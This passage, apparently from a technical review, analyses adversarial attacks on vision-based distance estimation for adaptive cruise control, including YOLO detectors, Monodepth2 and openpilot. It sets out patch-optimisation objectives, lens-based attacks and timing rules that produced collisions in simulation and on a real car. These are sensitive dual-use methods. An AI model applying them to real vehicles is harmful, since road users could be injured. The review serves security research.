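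To explain the result, Choi and Tian plotted many perturbed versions of one image by similarity. The versions made with the objectness loss overlapped with those made with the box loss and those made with the label loss, but the latter two groups did not overlap with each other. Choi and Tian infer that an objectness attack is more likely to disturb the box and the label as well. The plot is only suggestive because it compresses a very large number of dimensions into two. A more direct explanation is that YOLO discards a candidate with low objectness, however good its box and label are.

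The lost mAP50 points don't equal the share of cars that disappeared, because Choi and Tian also saw many false boxes under the objectness attack, and these lower mAP50 too. The comparison also can't show which attack would cause the largest distance error, because Choi and Tian did not report box sizes or distances. The localization attack may have resized many boxes without affecting the score, as long as their IoU stayed at 0.5 or more.

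### What changes with YOLOv8

YOLOv8 has no separate objectness output. *Fracture Detection in Pediatric Wrist Trauma X-ray Images Using YOLOv8 Algorithm* (2023) describes a network with only a classification branch and a box branch. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) mentions an objectness score in YOLOv8, but the detector's usual loss has no objectness term.

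An attack can still make detections disappear, because YOLOv8 uses class confidence to decide which candidates to keep. Its classification loss also covers background candidates, for which the correct confidence is zero in every class. Raising this loss can therefore suppress the lead vehicle and create false boxes, as raising the objectness loss did in YOLOv4. The weak results of Choi and Tian's classification attack don't apply to YOLOv8, because the classification loss they attacked did not also serve as an objectness loss.

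*Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of the YOLO versions from one developer, explains that YOLOv8 predicts boxes from points in the image instead of adjusting preset anchors. The network estimates how far each edge of the box is from such a point. So the YOLOv3 rule that a given error in one output changes every box width by the same percentage doesn't apply directly. An attacker can still narrow the box by moving its left and right edges inwards.

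In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) attacked YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model. A small robot car called a Duckiebot sent its camera images to a server, which ran the detector and returned steering and speed commands. The researchers trained the detector on images from the robot's camera and used about 30% of their 2,414 images for testing. They assumed the attacker had access to the server and could alter each image before the detector processed it. Both FGSM and PGD raised the full YOLOv8 loss, which combines box and class errors.

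The largest perturbation budget was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Al Islam and El-Wakeel equate this with 8 of 255 levels, though it is closer to 10. They measured precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects it finds.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| FGSM, largest budget | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| PGD, largest budget | 0.22 | 0.15 |

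If each pair of values comes from the same score threshold, the number of wrong boxes (false or badly placed) can also be calculated from them. For every 100 real objects in the unaltered images, the detector found 68 and produced about 25 wrong boxes. Under PGD, it found 15 and produced about 53 wrong boxes. Under FGSM, the weaker attack, it found 46 but produced about 75 wrong boxes.

In the example images, FGSM lowered the detector's confidence and eventually hid vehicles, but most of the remaining boxes stayed in place. PGD created false boxes at small perturbation budgets and hid several vehicles and traffic lights at larger ones. At the middle budget, it also often made the detector label stop signs and traffic lights as vehicles. A distance system might then treat these objects as possible lead vehicles.

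These results show that YOLOv8 is vulnerable even though it has no objectness output. They don't show what the robot would have done under attack, because the published driving tests covered network delays and lost data but not the image attacks. The detector was also fairly weak before the attacks, missing about a third of the objects in unaltered images.

### Does a printed patch still work when the camera moves?

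In the attacks on YOLOv4 and YOLOv8n above, the attacker changed the image data after the camera had recorded it. A physical patch has to work as the camera records it, and its appearance changes with distance, viewing angle and light as the car moves. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch half a metre wide covers 25 pixels at 20 metres and 125 pixels at 4 metres. The camera can't resolve the fine parts of the pattern from far away, and the pattern may affect the network differently when it appears larger up close.

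Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) concluded in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this made physical attacks largely harmless to cars. They perturbed images of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. YOLO detected the signs from their iterative attack, an early form of PGD, 45% as often as unaltered printed signs at 0.5 metres and 96% as often at 1.5 metres.

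Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. YOLO rarely failed to recognise the perturbed signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and was correct in the rest. They argued that a majority vote over recent frames would correct such brief errors, especially since YOLO would usually be right in the first frames, taken from farther away.

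The photographs are weaker evidence than they appear from the percentages. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs, so the perturbations had few detections to suppress. They were also not designed for changing views. Lu and colleagues limited their claim to the methods of the time and asked whether anyone could build an attack that works under most viewing conditions.

Later attacks build these changes into the calculation. The method, expectation over transformation, looks for a patch p that minimises an average:

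min over p of E_T[L_hide(x, T(p))]

T is a random change in the patch's size, position or lighting, and E_T is the average over many such changes. L_hide is high when the detector is confident about the target object, so a low average means the object stays hidden under many conditions.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a patch of this kind on a real stop sign. A vehicle with a camera approached the sign from 20 metres away on a private road. The attack counted as successful if YOLO missed the sign, mislabelled it or placed the box badly.

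| Distance to the sign | Share of frames in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 20–12 m | 0 |
| 12–8 m | 78% |
| 8–4 m | 100% |
| 4–1 m | 46% |

According to Wu and colleagues, the patch failed beyond 12 metres because the camera could not capture enough of the pattern, and it worked less well below 4 metres because its training included few views that close. In a separate test at 20 kilometres per hour, with a wide-angle camera taking ten images per second, two versions of the patch succeeded in 72% and 76% of frames.

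Cao and colleagues drove at about 7 kilometres per hour towards a person with a printed patch on their chest, starting 20 metres away. YOLOv4-tiny, a small version of YOLOv4, missed the person continuously for 2.3 seconds, from about 4 metres away until the vehicle reached them. Three earlier patches hid the person for 0.17 to 0.40 seconds in the same set-up.

Patches can therefore survive camera motion, contrary to the broad conclusion Lu and colleagues drew in 2017. A majority vote would not have helped between 12 and 4 metres from the stop sign. But they were right that detections from farther away can remain correct, and a system that stored its detection from 15 metres would have had useful information. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers the last 4 metres in 0.14 seconds, so a patch that works only at that range would matter much less than at walking pace.

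The argument that motion soon provides a better view is weaker for a lead vehicle than for a stop sign or a standing pedestrian, because the gap may hardly change for minutes in steady traffic. A patch on the lead vehicle could hide it for as long as the gap stayed within the patch's working range. At 30 metres per second and a headway time of 1.5 seconds, however, the gap is 45 metres, more than twice the starting distance in either test. The motion tests in *SwitchPatch* (2025) were at even shorter range. A ground robot started 15 metres from the patch and moved at 5 metres per second, and a car approached another vehicle from 10 metres.

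There is less evidence for patches on vehicles. In another test, Wu and colleagues added patches digitally to 218 images of cars, which avoided the difficulties of printing and filming them. The attack succeeded in 87% to 91% of the images. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, placed patches on the backs and sides of trucks in the driving simulator CARLA. In their example images, the patches shifted bounding boxes and created false ones. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues also filmed printed patches on real vehicles, but published only example images from these tests, without speeds, distances or success rates.

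### Detection scores and distance errors

Most of these studies measure whether the detector still finds and labels objects correctly. Choi and Tian, and Zhu and colleagues, use versions of mAP. So does *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), which tests models from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9. Al Islam and El-Wakeel report precision and recall, and Wu and colleagues report the share of failed detections. None of them gives the change in box size or the resulting distance error in metres.

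Cao and colleagues argue that mAP exaggerates the danger of patches. A patch can split the detection of a person into several overlapping boxes or shrink it until its IoU falls below 0.5. mAP drops in both cases, but the detector still outputs a box that the car can brake for. They therefore count an attack as successful only if no box overlaps the person at all.

Their criterion suits a system that stops for any pedestrian in its path, but it is too lenient for one that calculates distance from box size. In a trial run, Cao and colleagues optimised a patch solely to reduce the IoU, which fell to about 0.6. They considered the attack a failure because the detector still found the person. But if the box of a car 30 metres ahead shrank around its centre to an IoU of 0.6, the width formula would give almost 39 metres. The box would still count as correct under mAP50.

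*ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) measured both box size and distance, and found that smaller boxes raised the mean distance error from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. However, the attack tampers with YOLO's training data instead of perturbing the input of a normally trained detector. YOLO learns to draw smaller boxes whenever a certain image appears on a car.

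## How large are the distance errors that attacks have produced?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured average distance errors of up to 34 metres. These errors came from attacks on Supercombo, a network that estimates the distance to the lead vehicle without bounding boxes. The researchers separately attacked YOLOv8, but they used it to detect stop signs, so those results include no distances.

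### Distance errors in Supercombo

The distance test used driving videos from comma2k19, a public collection of commutes. In each frame, Chen and colleagues altered only the region showing the lead vehicle. They then compared Supercombo's distance estimate with its estimate for the unaltered frame and averaged the differences within four distance ranges. The results are changes in Supercombo's estimate, not errors relative to a measured distance. If Supercombo already placed a car 2 metres too far away, the signed distance error would be 2 metres larger than the change.

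They compared random (Gaussian) noise with three computed attacks: FGSM; Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size; and CAP-Attack, which Zhou, Chen and colleagues designed for their study of ACC. CAP-Attack computes a patch on the lead vehicle for every frame. It starts from the previous frame's patch, adjusts it to the vehicle's new position and size, and balances two aims, increasing the distance estimate and making the change less visible.

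| Average shift in the distance estimate | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 m | 0.01 m | 0.03 m | 0.14 m |
| FGSM | 18.34 m | 4.25 m | 3.92 m | 4.65 m |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 m | 8.43 m | 8.11 m | 8.49 m |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 m | 6.73 m | 6.42 m | 6.83 m |

Within 20 metres, Auto-PGD shifts the distance estimate by more than the actual distance to the car ahead. At 70 metres, the shift is about 12% of the distance, close to the 11% mean error that *Dist-YOLO* had on KITTI without an attack. The comparison is rough because *Dist-YOLO*'s errors go in both directions, while the attack mostly makes the car seem farther away.

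A vehicle's size in the image can't fully explain why attacks work better at short range. Chen and colleagues suggest this explanation because a near vehicle fills more of the image, which gives the perturbation more pixels. The number of pixels on a vehicle falls with the square of the distance, so a car at 70 metres covers less than a fifth of the area it covers at 30. Yet the average shift under Auto-PGD is almost the same in both ranges. A slight change in a distant vehicle's apparent size shifts the distance estimate by more metres, which may offset the smaller area, but that would not explain the sharp rise in the average shift below 20 metres.

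Going by these averages, Auto-PGD would also make a car at 10 metres appear farther away than one at 30 metres, at about 44 metres compared with 38. An attack that gradually stretched every distance would not reverse their order. Supercombo may sometimes fail to detect a near car and instead output the distance of another vehicle or a typical following distance, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

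### Opposite errors can cancel

The published averages are signed, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Negative values in the same study's defence tests, down to −43.04 metres, show this. If noise made the car seem 5 metres too far away in half the frames and 5 metres too near in the other half, the average would be zero. Supercombo may be fairly robust to random changes, as Chen and colleagues conclude from the small averages for Gaussian noise, but those averages alone don't establish it.

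For the computed attacks, the average size of the shifts, ignoring their direction, must be at least as large as the signed average, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel in the signed average. But a few extreme frames could account for most of the effect. A shift of 138 metres in every fourth frame, with no change in the others, would give almost the same average as a steady shift of 34.45 metres. The paper doesn't report the spread of the errors or how long they lasted. Their duration matters because a tracker would suppress only brief jumps.

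Average errors are also more likely to be positive at short distances. The estimate for a car 10 metres away can be at most 10 metres too low, but it can be 50 or 100 metres too high. The average error could therefore be strongly positive even if an attack raised and lowered the estimate equally often.

### The strongest distance attack barely affected stop signs

For the YOLOv8 test, Chen and colleagues set up the detector to recognise only stop signs. They replaced CAP-Attack with RP2 (robust physical perturbations), which optimises a pattern on the sign's surface for different viewing conditions. Lower scores in the table mean more successful attacks.

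| Attack on stop-sign detection | mAP50 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 70.49% | 95.86% | 63.06% |
| FGSM | 72.65% | 89.74% | 61.04% |
| Auto-PGD | 95.09% | 99.00% | 89.34% |
| RP2 | 88.97% | 98.67% | 83.77% |

Auto-PGD caused the largest distance errors in Supercombo but did the least damage to the stop sign detector, where random noise lowered mAP50 the most. Chen and colleagues attribute Auto-PGD's weak result to the detector having only one class, so an attack can't make it confuse a stop sign with another object. But the same restriction applied to FGSM, which lowered mAP50 far more, so the number of classes doesn't explain the difference between the two attacks.

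Different attack settings are a more likely explanation. Auto-PGD keeps the most damaging perturbation it finds, so with the same loss function and limit on pixel changes, it should usually raise the loss at least as much as FGSM's single step. In Al Islam and El-Wakeel's tests on YOLOv8n, the many-step attack was clearly stronger. The random-noise result also suggests that the settings differed, because noise uses no information about the detector and normally needs much larger pixel changes to do the same damage.

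The paper doesn't give the budgets, noise strength or number of steps, although its code is public, so its results can't show which method is inherently stronger for either stop signs or distance.

The choice of score may also matter, because mAP50 tolerates moderate changes in a box's position or size. Chen and colleagues did not report box sizes, so their results don't show whether it does.

### Could a YOLO box produce a 34-metre error?

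The table shows how much an attack would have to shrink the box in a width-based system to reproduce Auto-PGD's average shifts. It uses the earlier example of a 1.8-metre-wide car and a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The IoU is calculated for a box whose height shrinks by the same percentage as its width and whose centre stays in place.

| True distance | Shift to reproduce | True box width | Width needed | Share of true width | IoU with the true box |
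|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | +34.45 m | 120 px | 36 px | 30% | 0.09 |
| 30 m | +8.43 m | 60 px | 47 px | 78% | 0.61 |
| 50 m | +8.11 m | 36 px | 31 px | 86% | 0.74 |
| 70 m | +8.49 m | 26 px | 23 px | 89% | 0.80 |

The box at 15 metres would cover only 9% of the true box's area, so mAP50 would count the car as missed. Even a box of the correct height but half the car's width, with an IoU of exactly 0.5, would give a distance of 30 metres, an error of 15 metres. A wrong label would not account for the difference either. With preset widths of 1.8 metres for a car and 2.5 metres for a truck, a car at 15 metres labelled as a truck would appear about 21 metres away.

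The shifts beyond 20 metres are much easier to reproduce. At 50 metres, the box would need to be only 5 pixels narrower, and mAP50 would still count it as correct. Supercombo's 8-metre shifts are therefore geometrically plausible for a YOLO system, but the geometry doesn't show that an attack could keep the box at the required size while the car moves.

A system that estimates distance from the point where the tyres meet the road is more vulnerable at short range. With the camera 1.2 metres above the road, the tyres of a car 15 metres away appear 80 pixels below the horizon. To make the car seem 49 metres away, an attack would have to raise the lower edge of the box to 24 pixels below the horizon. If the car is 1.5 metres high, the box would then cover only its upper 44%. That would still be a serious detector failure, but Cao and colleagues observed boxes around only the upper bodies of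 pedestrians after patch attacks.

These geometric limits don't apply to networks that output distance directly, such as *Dist-YOLO* and Supercombo, so a correct bounding box doesn't rule out errors of tens of metres. It is unknown how easily an attacker could cause such errors in *Dist-YOLO*, because the two networks differ in structure and training.

### Measured errors from shrunken YOLO boxes

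No published study appears to have measured, in metres, how an adversarial perturbation changes the distance estimates of a normally trained YOLO system that gets them from bounding boxes or from an extra detector output. The closest result is from *ShrinkBox*, the training-data attack mentioned earlier, which Shahzad and colleagues tested on YOLOv9 and YOLOv10. It is a backdoor attack, meaning that a particular image pattern, called the trigger, activates it.

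They aimed to make cars seem 5 metres farther away. To decide how much to shrink each training box, they fitted a curve that relates distance d to box height h:

d = k/h + c

Here k and c are constants fitted to the data. The researchers calculated a distance from each car's box height, added 5 metres, and solved the equation for the new box height. They reduced the width by the same percentage and added a conspicuous patch to the car's image as the trigger. *DECADE*, the distance network described earlier, then estimated distances from the trained detector's boxes.

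The test covered 1,701 cars between 10 and 60 metres away. The largest mean error was the 5.51 metres mentioned earlier, which was close to the intended shift. The error depended on how reliably the detector had learned to predict the smaller boxes. When the smallest YOLOv10 model was trained with only 1% of the eligible cars altered, the attack shrank about a third of the boxes enough to count as successful, and the mean error was 2.56 metres. Without the trigger, the errors stayed close to those of a normal detector.

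The 5.51-metre error is not an upper limit, because the researchers chose the 5-metre target to keep the changes to the training boxes inconspicuous. The result doesn't show that an attacker could achieve the same precision by perturbing the images fed to an untampered detector.

Shahzad and colleagues write that mAP does not reveal the attack, but they scored the detector against the shrunken boxes. Scoring it against correct boxes might show a drop under a strict IoU threshold, but mAP50 would often not change. Under the pinhole formula, a box shrunk enough to add 5 metres to the estimated distance still has an IoU above 0.5 with the correct box for any car more than about 12 metres away.

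### Attacks on depth networks

Some YOLO systems estimate distance with a depth network, where box size doesn't limit the error. *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020) tested four such networks with attacks that changed each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. White-box attacks raised the estimation error to as much as ten times its original value. Perturbations computed on a different network raised it to as much as four times.

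Targeted attacks raised the average estimated distance from around 20 metres to as much as 80. This average describes the depth estimates as a whole, so it doesn't measure the gap to a lead vehicle. The attacks altered the image data directly and did not have to work through a camera.

If a patch on a car changes only the estimated depths of the pixels it covers, it may hardly affect a system that uses the median depth inside YOLO's box. The attacker needs a patch that also changes the estimated depth of much of the uncovered car.

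Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, designed their attack to change the estimated depth of the whole car, including the parts the patch doesn't cover. For each pixel, they measured the difference e between the estimated depth and the false depth they wanted. They optimised the patch to reduce e² for the pixels under it and exp(e) for those on the rest of the car. The exponential rises more steeply than the square at every value of e, so the optimisation gives more weight to the uncovered parts.

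The researchers also optimised the patch's shape and position, and placed the altered car in many street scenes at different sizes, angles and brightness levels. Their main target was Monodepth2, a widely used depth network. The patches in the comparison covered about a ninth of the car.

| Patch | Share of the car's pixels affected | Mean depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patch with a fixed target depth | 44% | 1.45 m |
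| Earlier patch with an optimised position | 83% | 7.19 m |
| Zhao and colleagues, square term only | 95% | 7.34 m |
| Zhao and colleagues, exponential term only | 98% | 17.72 m |
| Zhao and colleagues, both terms | 98% | 19.18 m |

The exponential term contributed most of the gain. The patch's outline made little difference. Rectangular, circular and four-sided patches all produced errors of about 19 metres when the goal was to make the car seem farther away. When the goal was to blend the car into the background, the errors were between 9.5 and 11.7 metres.

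Zhao and colleagues consistently describe the error values as metres, although the printed formula divides by the original depth, which would give a ratio. Metres are more plausible. In one of their examples, the original depth is 6.77 metres and the error is 19.17, which would put the car about 26 metres away if the error is in metres, but almost 137 metres away if it is a ratio.

In another test, on a real car 7 metres from the camera, the patches caused errors of more than 7 metres, so the car could seem twice as far away as it was. Strong light reduced the effect because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

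*Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used a texture fitted to the vehicle's surface instead of a flat patch. The mean error exceeded 20 metres at viewing angles of 60 to 120 degrees and 230 to 300 degrees. These ranges cover just over a third of a full circle, but a following car sees the lead vehicle from almost the same direction all the time. Most of the attacks compared in the paper were effective within 9 metres and became weaker at longer distances.

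### Lenses that change the size of the image

An attack can also change the light before it reaches the camera. In *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested extra lenses in front of a camera. A concave lens makes the lead vehicle look smaller, so it should seem farther away, while a convex lens should make it seem nearer. The attacker doesn't need a gradient or any knowledge of the network, so this isn't an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense.

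The system they tested, one of the YOLO designs described at the start, used YOLOv8 to find the vehicle and Monodepth2 to estimate the depths inside its box. They first simulated the lenses by resizing images. The last column below shows what the pinhole formula would give for the same change in the vehicle's size.

| Simulated change | Depth before | Depth after | Pinhole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
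| Whole image cropped to 0.6 and enlarged | 21.08 m | 14.00 m | 12.6 m |
| Only the vehicle's region enlarged to 2 times | 24.66 m | 17.29 m | 12.3 m |
| Only the vehicle's region enlarged to 3 times | 24.66 m | 11.37 m | 8.2 m |
| Only the vehicle's region shrunk to 0.8 | 13.97 m | 14.30 m | 17.5 m |
| Only the vehicle's region shrunk to 0.6 | 13.97 m | 14.78 m | 23.3 m |

Shrinking the vehicle's region to 0.6 of its size added less than a metre to Monodepth2's depth estimate, whereas the pinhole formula would give an increase of more than 9 metres. Zhou, Yan and colleagues based their attack on the inverse relation between size and depth, but Monodepth2 evidently also used other information, perhaps the road around the vehicle. An attack that shrinks the vehicle can therefore cause a large error in a box-based system and almost none in one that uses a depth network.

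They then placed real lenses in front of a camera on a test car and in front of a phone. The next table shows the concave lens setting that should have increased the distance most.

| True distance | Intended estimate | Car camera, without → with lens | Phone, without → with lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 8.78 m | 6.50 → 5.13 m | 6.89 → 6.89 m |
| 9 m | 13.19 m | 8.60 → 10.56 m | 9.94 → 13.62 m |
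| 12 m | 17.60 m | 11.67 → 12.26 m | 12.67 → 16.73 m |

The largest increase in estimated distance in this setting was about 4 metres. When the car's camera was 6 metres away, the lens instead made the vehicle seem more than a metre nearer. All the test distances were much shorter than the 45-metre gap in the earlier driving example.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues report average error rates of 11.48% for concave lenses and 29.84% for convex ones. These figures are deviations from the distance the attacker intended, so a lower value means a more successful attack. They are a poor measure of how far the estimate was from the true distance. Some of the concave lens settings were meant to change the estimated distance by only 1 or 2%, so with those settings an accurate estimate of the true distance would also have counted as a successful attack.

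The convex lenses blurred the image, and YOLOv8 sometimes failed to detect the vehicle. The 29.84% average excludes these cases. Judging from the published averages, detection failed in 6 of the 27 convex-lens settings tested with the car's camera.

In the extended study *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) searched for lens strengths that changed the estimated depth inside YOLOv8's box while changing the rest of the scene as little as possible. The search lowered the average deviation from the intended depth by 6.26%. They ran it only on digital images, with nine levels of simulated blur, because they found it hard to match the blur to a real lens's.

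## When does a wrong distance lead to a collision?

A distance error causes a collision when it is large compared with the gap that ACC tries to keep and lasts long enough for the car to close that gap.

Suppose an ACC system keeps a headway time of 1.5 seconds and an attack adds 15 metres to every distance estimate. At a speed of v metres per second, the system adjusts the car's speed until the estimated gap is 1.5v metres. The true gap is then

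d = 1.5v − 15

| Speed | Intended gap | True gap | True headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 45 m | 30 m | 1.0 s |
| 25 m/s | 37.5 m | 22.5 m | 0.9 s |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 15 m | 0.75 s |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 7.5 m | 0.5 s |
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 0 m | 0 s |

At motorway speed, the ego vehicle follows too closely but doesn't hit the lead vehicle. If traffic slows down, the gap reaches zero at 10 metres per second, while both vehicles are still moving. The collision could be fairly gentle. The gap shrinks by 1.5 metres for every metre per second of speed lost, so if the ego vehicle slows by 2 metres per second each second, it hits the lead vehicle at a closing speed of 3 metres per second.

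Sudden braking is more dangerous at higher speed. If both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the ego vehicle needs a time headway at least as long as its delay in starting to brake. At 25 metres per second, the distance error cuts the longest safe delay from 1.5 to 0.9 seconds.

The example assumes that ACC holds the gap exactly, that the error is the same at every distance, and that no radar, emergency braking or driver steps in. It also leaves no gap at standstill, whereas real systems stop a few metres behind the car ahead. Guo, Dipalma and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Attack on DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, give the rule that openpilot 0.8.3 used:

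d_safe = 1.8v + 1.8(v − u) + (v² − u²)/(2 · 9.81) + 4

When the ego speed v equals the lead speed u, the rule sets a distance of 1.8v + 4 metres. A constant error of 15 metres would reduce this to 1.8v − 11 metres, which reaches zero at about 6 metres per second instead of 10.

In steady following, overestimating the distance by a fixed amount leads to contact once that amount reaches the target gap. Overestimating it by a fixed factor does not lead to contact, because the car still keeps the same fraction of the target gap at every speed.

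### Collisions with openpilot in simulated traffic

Zhou and colleagues ran openpilot 0.8.9 in the driving simulator CARLA in a closed-loop test, where the model's outputs control the car and so change the images the model receives next. The ego vehicle started 75 metres behind the lead vehicle at 60 mph (27 metres per second). In the four scenarios, the lead vehicle held 35 mph, held 50 mph, slowed from 50 to 35 mph, or sped up from 35 to 50 mph.

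The researchers ran each attack method 1,000 times, for up to 50 seconds per run, with all safety interventions switched off. They counted an attack as successful if the ego vehicle hit the lead vehicle or the gap fell to zero.

They also worked out that unwanted acceleration is likely to end in a collision only when the headway is below a safe limit, for example 2 to 3 seconds, and the ego vehicle is faster than the lead vehicle. With a longer headway, the car has time to correct its speed, and if the lead vehicle is faster, the gap is growing anyway. Three of the four methods used this rule to set their start time and duration.

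| Perturbation | Timing | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Critical moments | 100% |
| Auto-PGD | Critical moments | 53.4% |
| Optimised | Random moments | 3.5% |
| Random values | Critical moments | 0.7% |

The 0.7% for random values suggests that openpilot rarely crashed in these scenarios unless the perturbation was effective. Auto-PGD had time for only five steps before the next camera image arrived, while the optimised attack, CAP-Attack, could build on its previous patch. Auto-PGD produced the larger average distance errors on the recorded videos in the previous section, so a ranking by average error doesn't necessarily hold once the car is moving.

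The difference between 100% and 3.5% is due to both when the attacks started and how long they lasted, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The attacks at random moments lasted only 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, while those at critical moments could continue as long as the situation remained critical. On a real car, openpilot limits acceleration to 2 metres per second squared and braking to 3.5. A car that was following at a steady distance could accelerate at its limit for 2.5 seconds, brake as soon as the attack ended, and gain only about 10 metres on the lead vehicle, so it would not collide if the gap was 25 metres at the start.

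The optimised attack also caused a collision in every test with camera heights from 1.1 to 1.7 metres and starting distances from 50 to 100 metres. It did the same in rain, under cloud and at sunset, with distance errors from 9.8 to 14.3 metres.

### Why the attack targets the trend

In the optimised attack, Zhou and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the predicted distances over time and compute a perturbation that raises the curve's slope. When the gap is shrinking, a higher slope makes it seem to shrink more slowly. They chose to raise the slope rather than push each distance estimate as high as possible because a sudden jump in distance could look like a fault.

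How fast the error grows also affects the controller, because a growing error makes the closing speed seem lower than it is. Openpilot's rule requires a larger gap when the ego vehicle is closing in. At 25 metres per second behind a lead vehicle travelling at 20, it requires 69 metres. If the error grew by 5 metres per second, both vehicles would seem to be travelling at the same speed, and the rule would require only 49 metres. The attack would therefore reduce the required gap while also making the actual gap seem larger.

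An attack can't hide a closing speed for long because the distance error has to keep growing, as with the scale error described earlier. Hiding a closing speed of 5 metres per second for 3 seconds takes an extra error of 15 metres.

Zhou and colleagues measured the size of the error at different distances on 200 videos from comma2k19, the collection of recorded commutes described earlier.

| Average shift in the distance estimate | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m | Over 80 m |
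|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised attack | 18.65 m | 16.15 m | 14.52 m | 8.65 m | 3.73 m |
| Random values | 0.70 m | 0.41 m | 0.28 m | 0.99 m | 0.08 m |

The optimised attack shifts the estimate more at short distances, where an error is more dangerous. Going by these averages, if a car closed from 70 metres to 10, the estimate would fall by only 50 metres instead of 60. The later test by Chen, Wang and colleagues found a different pattern for the same attack, with a shift of almost 30 metres at short range but less than 7 beyond 20 metres, so the exact values depend heavily on the set-up.

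These averages don't fully explain the collisions on the simulated motorway. Behind a lead vehicle at 35 mph (16 metres per second), the rule from version 0.8.3 gives a following distance of about 32 metres, so a constant error of 15 to 19 metres would leave a true gap of at least 13 metres. Version 0.8.9 may have followed more closely, but a collision at that speed still suggests that a constant error of average size wasn't the only cause. The errors may have been larger in the closed loop than on recorded video, the distorted closing speed may have added to them, or openpilot may have stopped detecting the lead vehicle at very short range.

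### Tests on a real car

Zhou and colleagues also installed openpilot 0.8.9 in a Lexus NX. With the car parked 10 to 50 metres behind another vehicle, the attack raised the distance estimate by 16.2 metres on average. They then drove the four scenarios on a road while running two copies of the network, one on the normal images and one on the altered images. The two copies' estimates differed by 15.3 metres on average. The 15-metre error in the worked example is therefore realistic for this version of openpilot.

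In a full test of adaptive cruise control (ACC), two remote-controlled robots moved a mock car made of plastic pipe with a picture of a car's rear attached. The Lexus approached from 50 metres away with its cruise speed set to 28 mph. Without the attack, openpilot recognised the mock car and followed it at about 5 mph. With the attack, the Lexus hit the mock car even though emergency braking was active.

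The constant-error model is enough to explain this collision. At 5 mph, the rule from version 0.8.3 sets a gap of 8 metres, much less than the average error of about 15 metres. The test shows that the attack can cause a collision outside a simulator, but only at low speed and with altered image data. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many times they ran it.

### A larger error in a newer version

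In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, a later study of openpilot 0.9.7, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) changed the distance estimate directly instead of attacking the image. They added 10 metres to the estimate when the true gap was below 80 metres, 15 metres when it was below 25, and 38 metres when it was below 20. They ran six scenarios in the simulator MetaDrive, in which the ego vehicle approached at 50 mph and the lead vehicle mostly drove at 30 mph.

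Without safety interventions, all 120 runs with added error ended in an accident. In 82.5% of them the ego vehicle hit the lead vehicle, and in the rest it left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it. Some of these accidents would have happened anyway, since openpilot also had 12 accidents in 120 runs without added error, 10 of them when the lead vehicle suddenly braked to a stop.

The result is unsurprising given the size of the added error. Behind a lead vehicle at a steady 30 mph, openpilot normally kept a gap of about 26 metres. At a true gap of just under 20 metres, the altered estimate was about 58 metres, so the system would be expected to speed up. Because the 38-metre error was larger than the intended gap, the estimate would have remained too high until contact.

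Chen, Xiao and colleagues took their error values from Zhou and colleagues, but the 38-metre error is about twice the 18.65-metre average that Zhou and colleagues report for recorded video at that range. The study by Chen, Xiao and colleagues therefore shows what a severe error does in a newer version, but not whether an image attack on that version could cause such an error.

The researchers also noticed that openpilot could no longer detect the lead vehicle once the gap shrank to around 2 metres, and that it then accelerated. An attack doesn't have to distort the distance estimate until contact if the camera system fails by itself at close range.

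### A patch on the truck ahead

Guo and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to test openpilot 0.8.3 against a patch on the back of a lead truck. The truck and patch were simulated, but a patch in the scene is closer to a physical attack than changing the camera data.

This version of openpilot ignored a lead vehicle if the network's confidence in it was below 0.5. It could therefore accelerate either because it had lost the truck or because the truck seemed far enough away. The patch aimed at both. Its adversarial objective was to minimise

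L_adv = E[−log(1 − s) − λ · d/d₀]

where s is the confidence, d is the estimated distance, d₀ is the true distance and λ sets the weight of the distance term. E is an average over simulated views at gaps of up to 20 metres. A lower value means less confidence in the truck, a greater estimated distance, or both.

In the published example, both vehicles drove at 40 mph until the truck slowed to a stop.

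| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 s | The truck began to slow, and the car later slowed behind it |
| 17 s | The patch took effect at a gap of 22.5 m |
| 19.5 s | The car began to accelerate |
| 22.5–24.5 s | Openpilot at times detected the truck again, and the car slowed slightly |
| 26.6 s | The car hit the truck |

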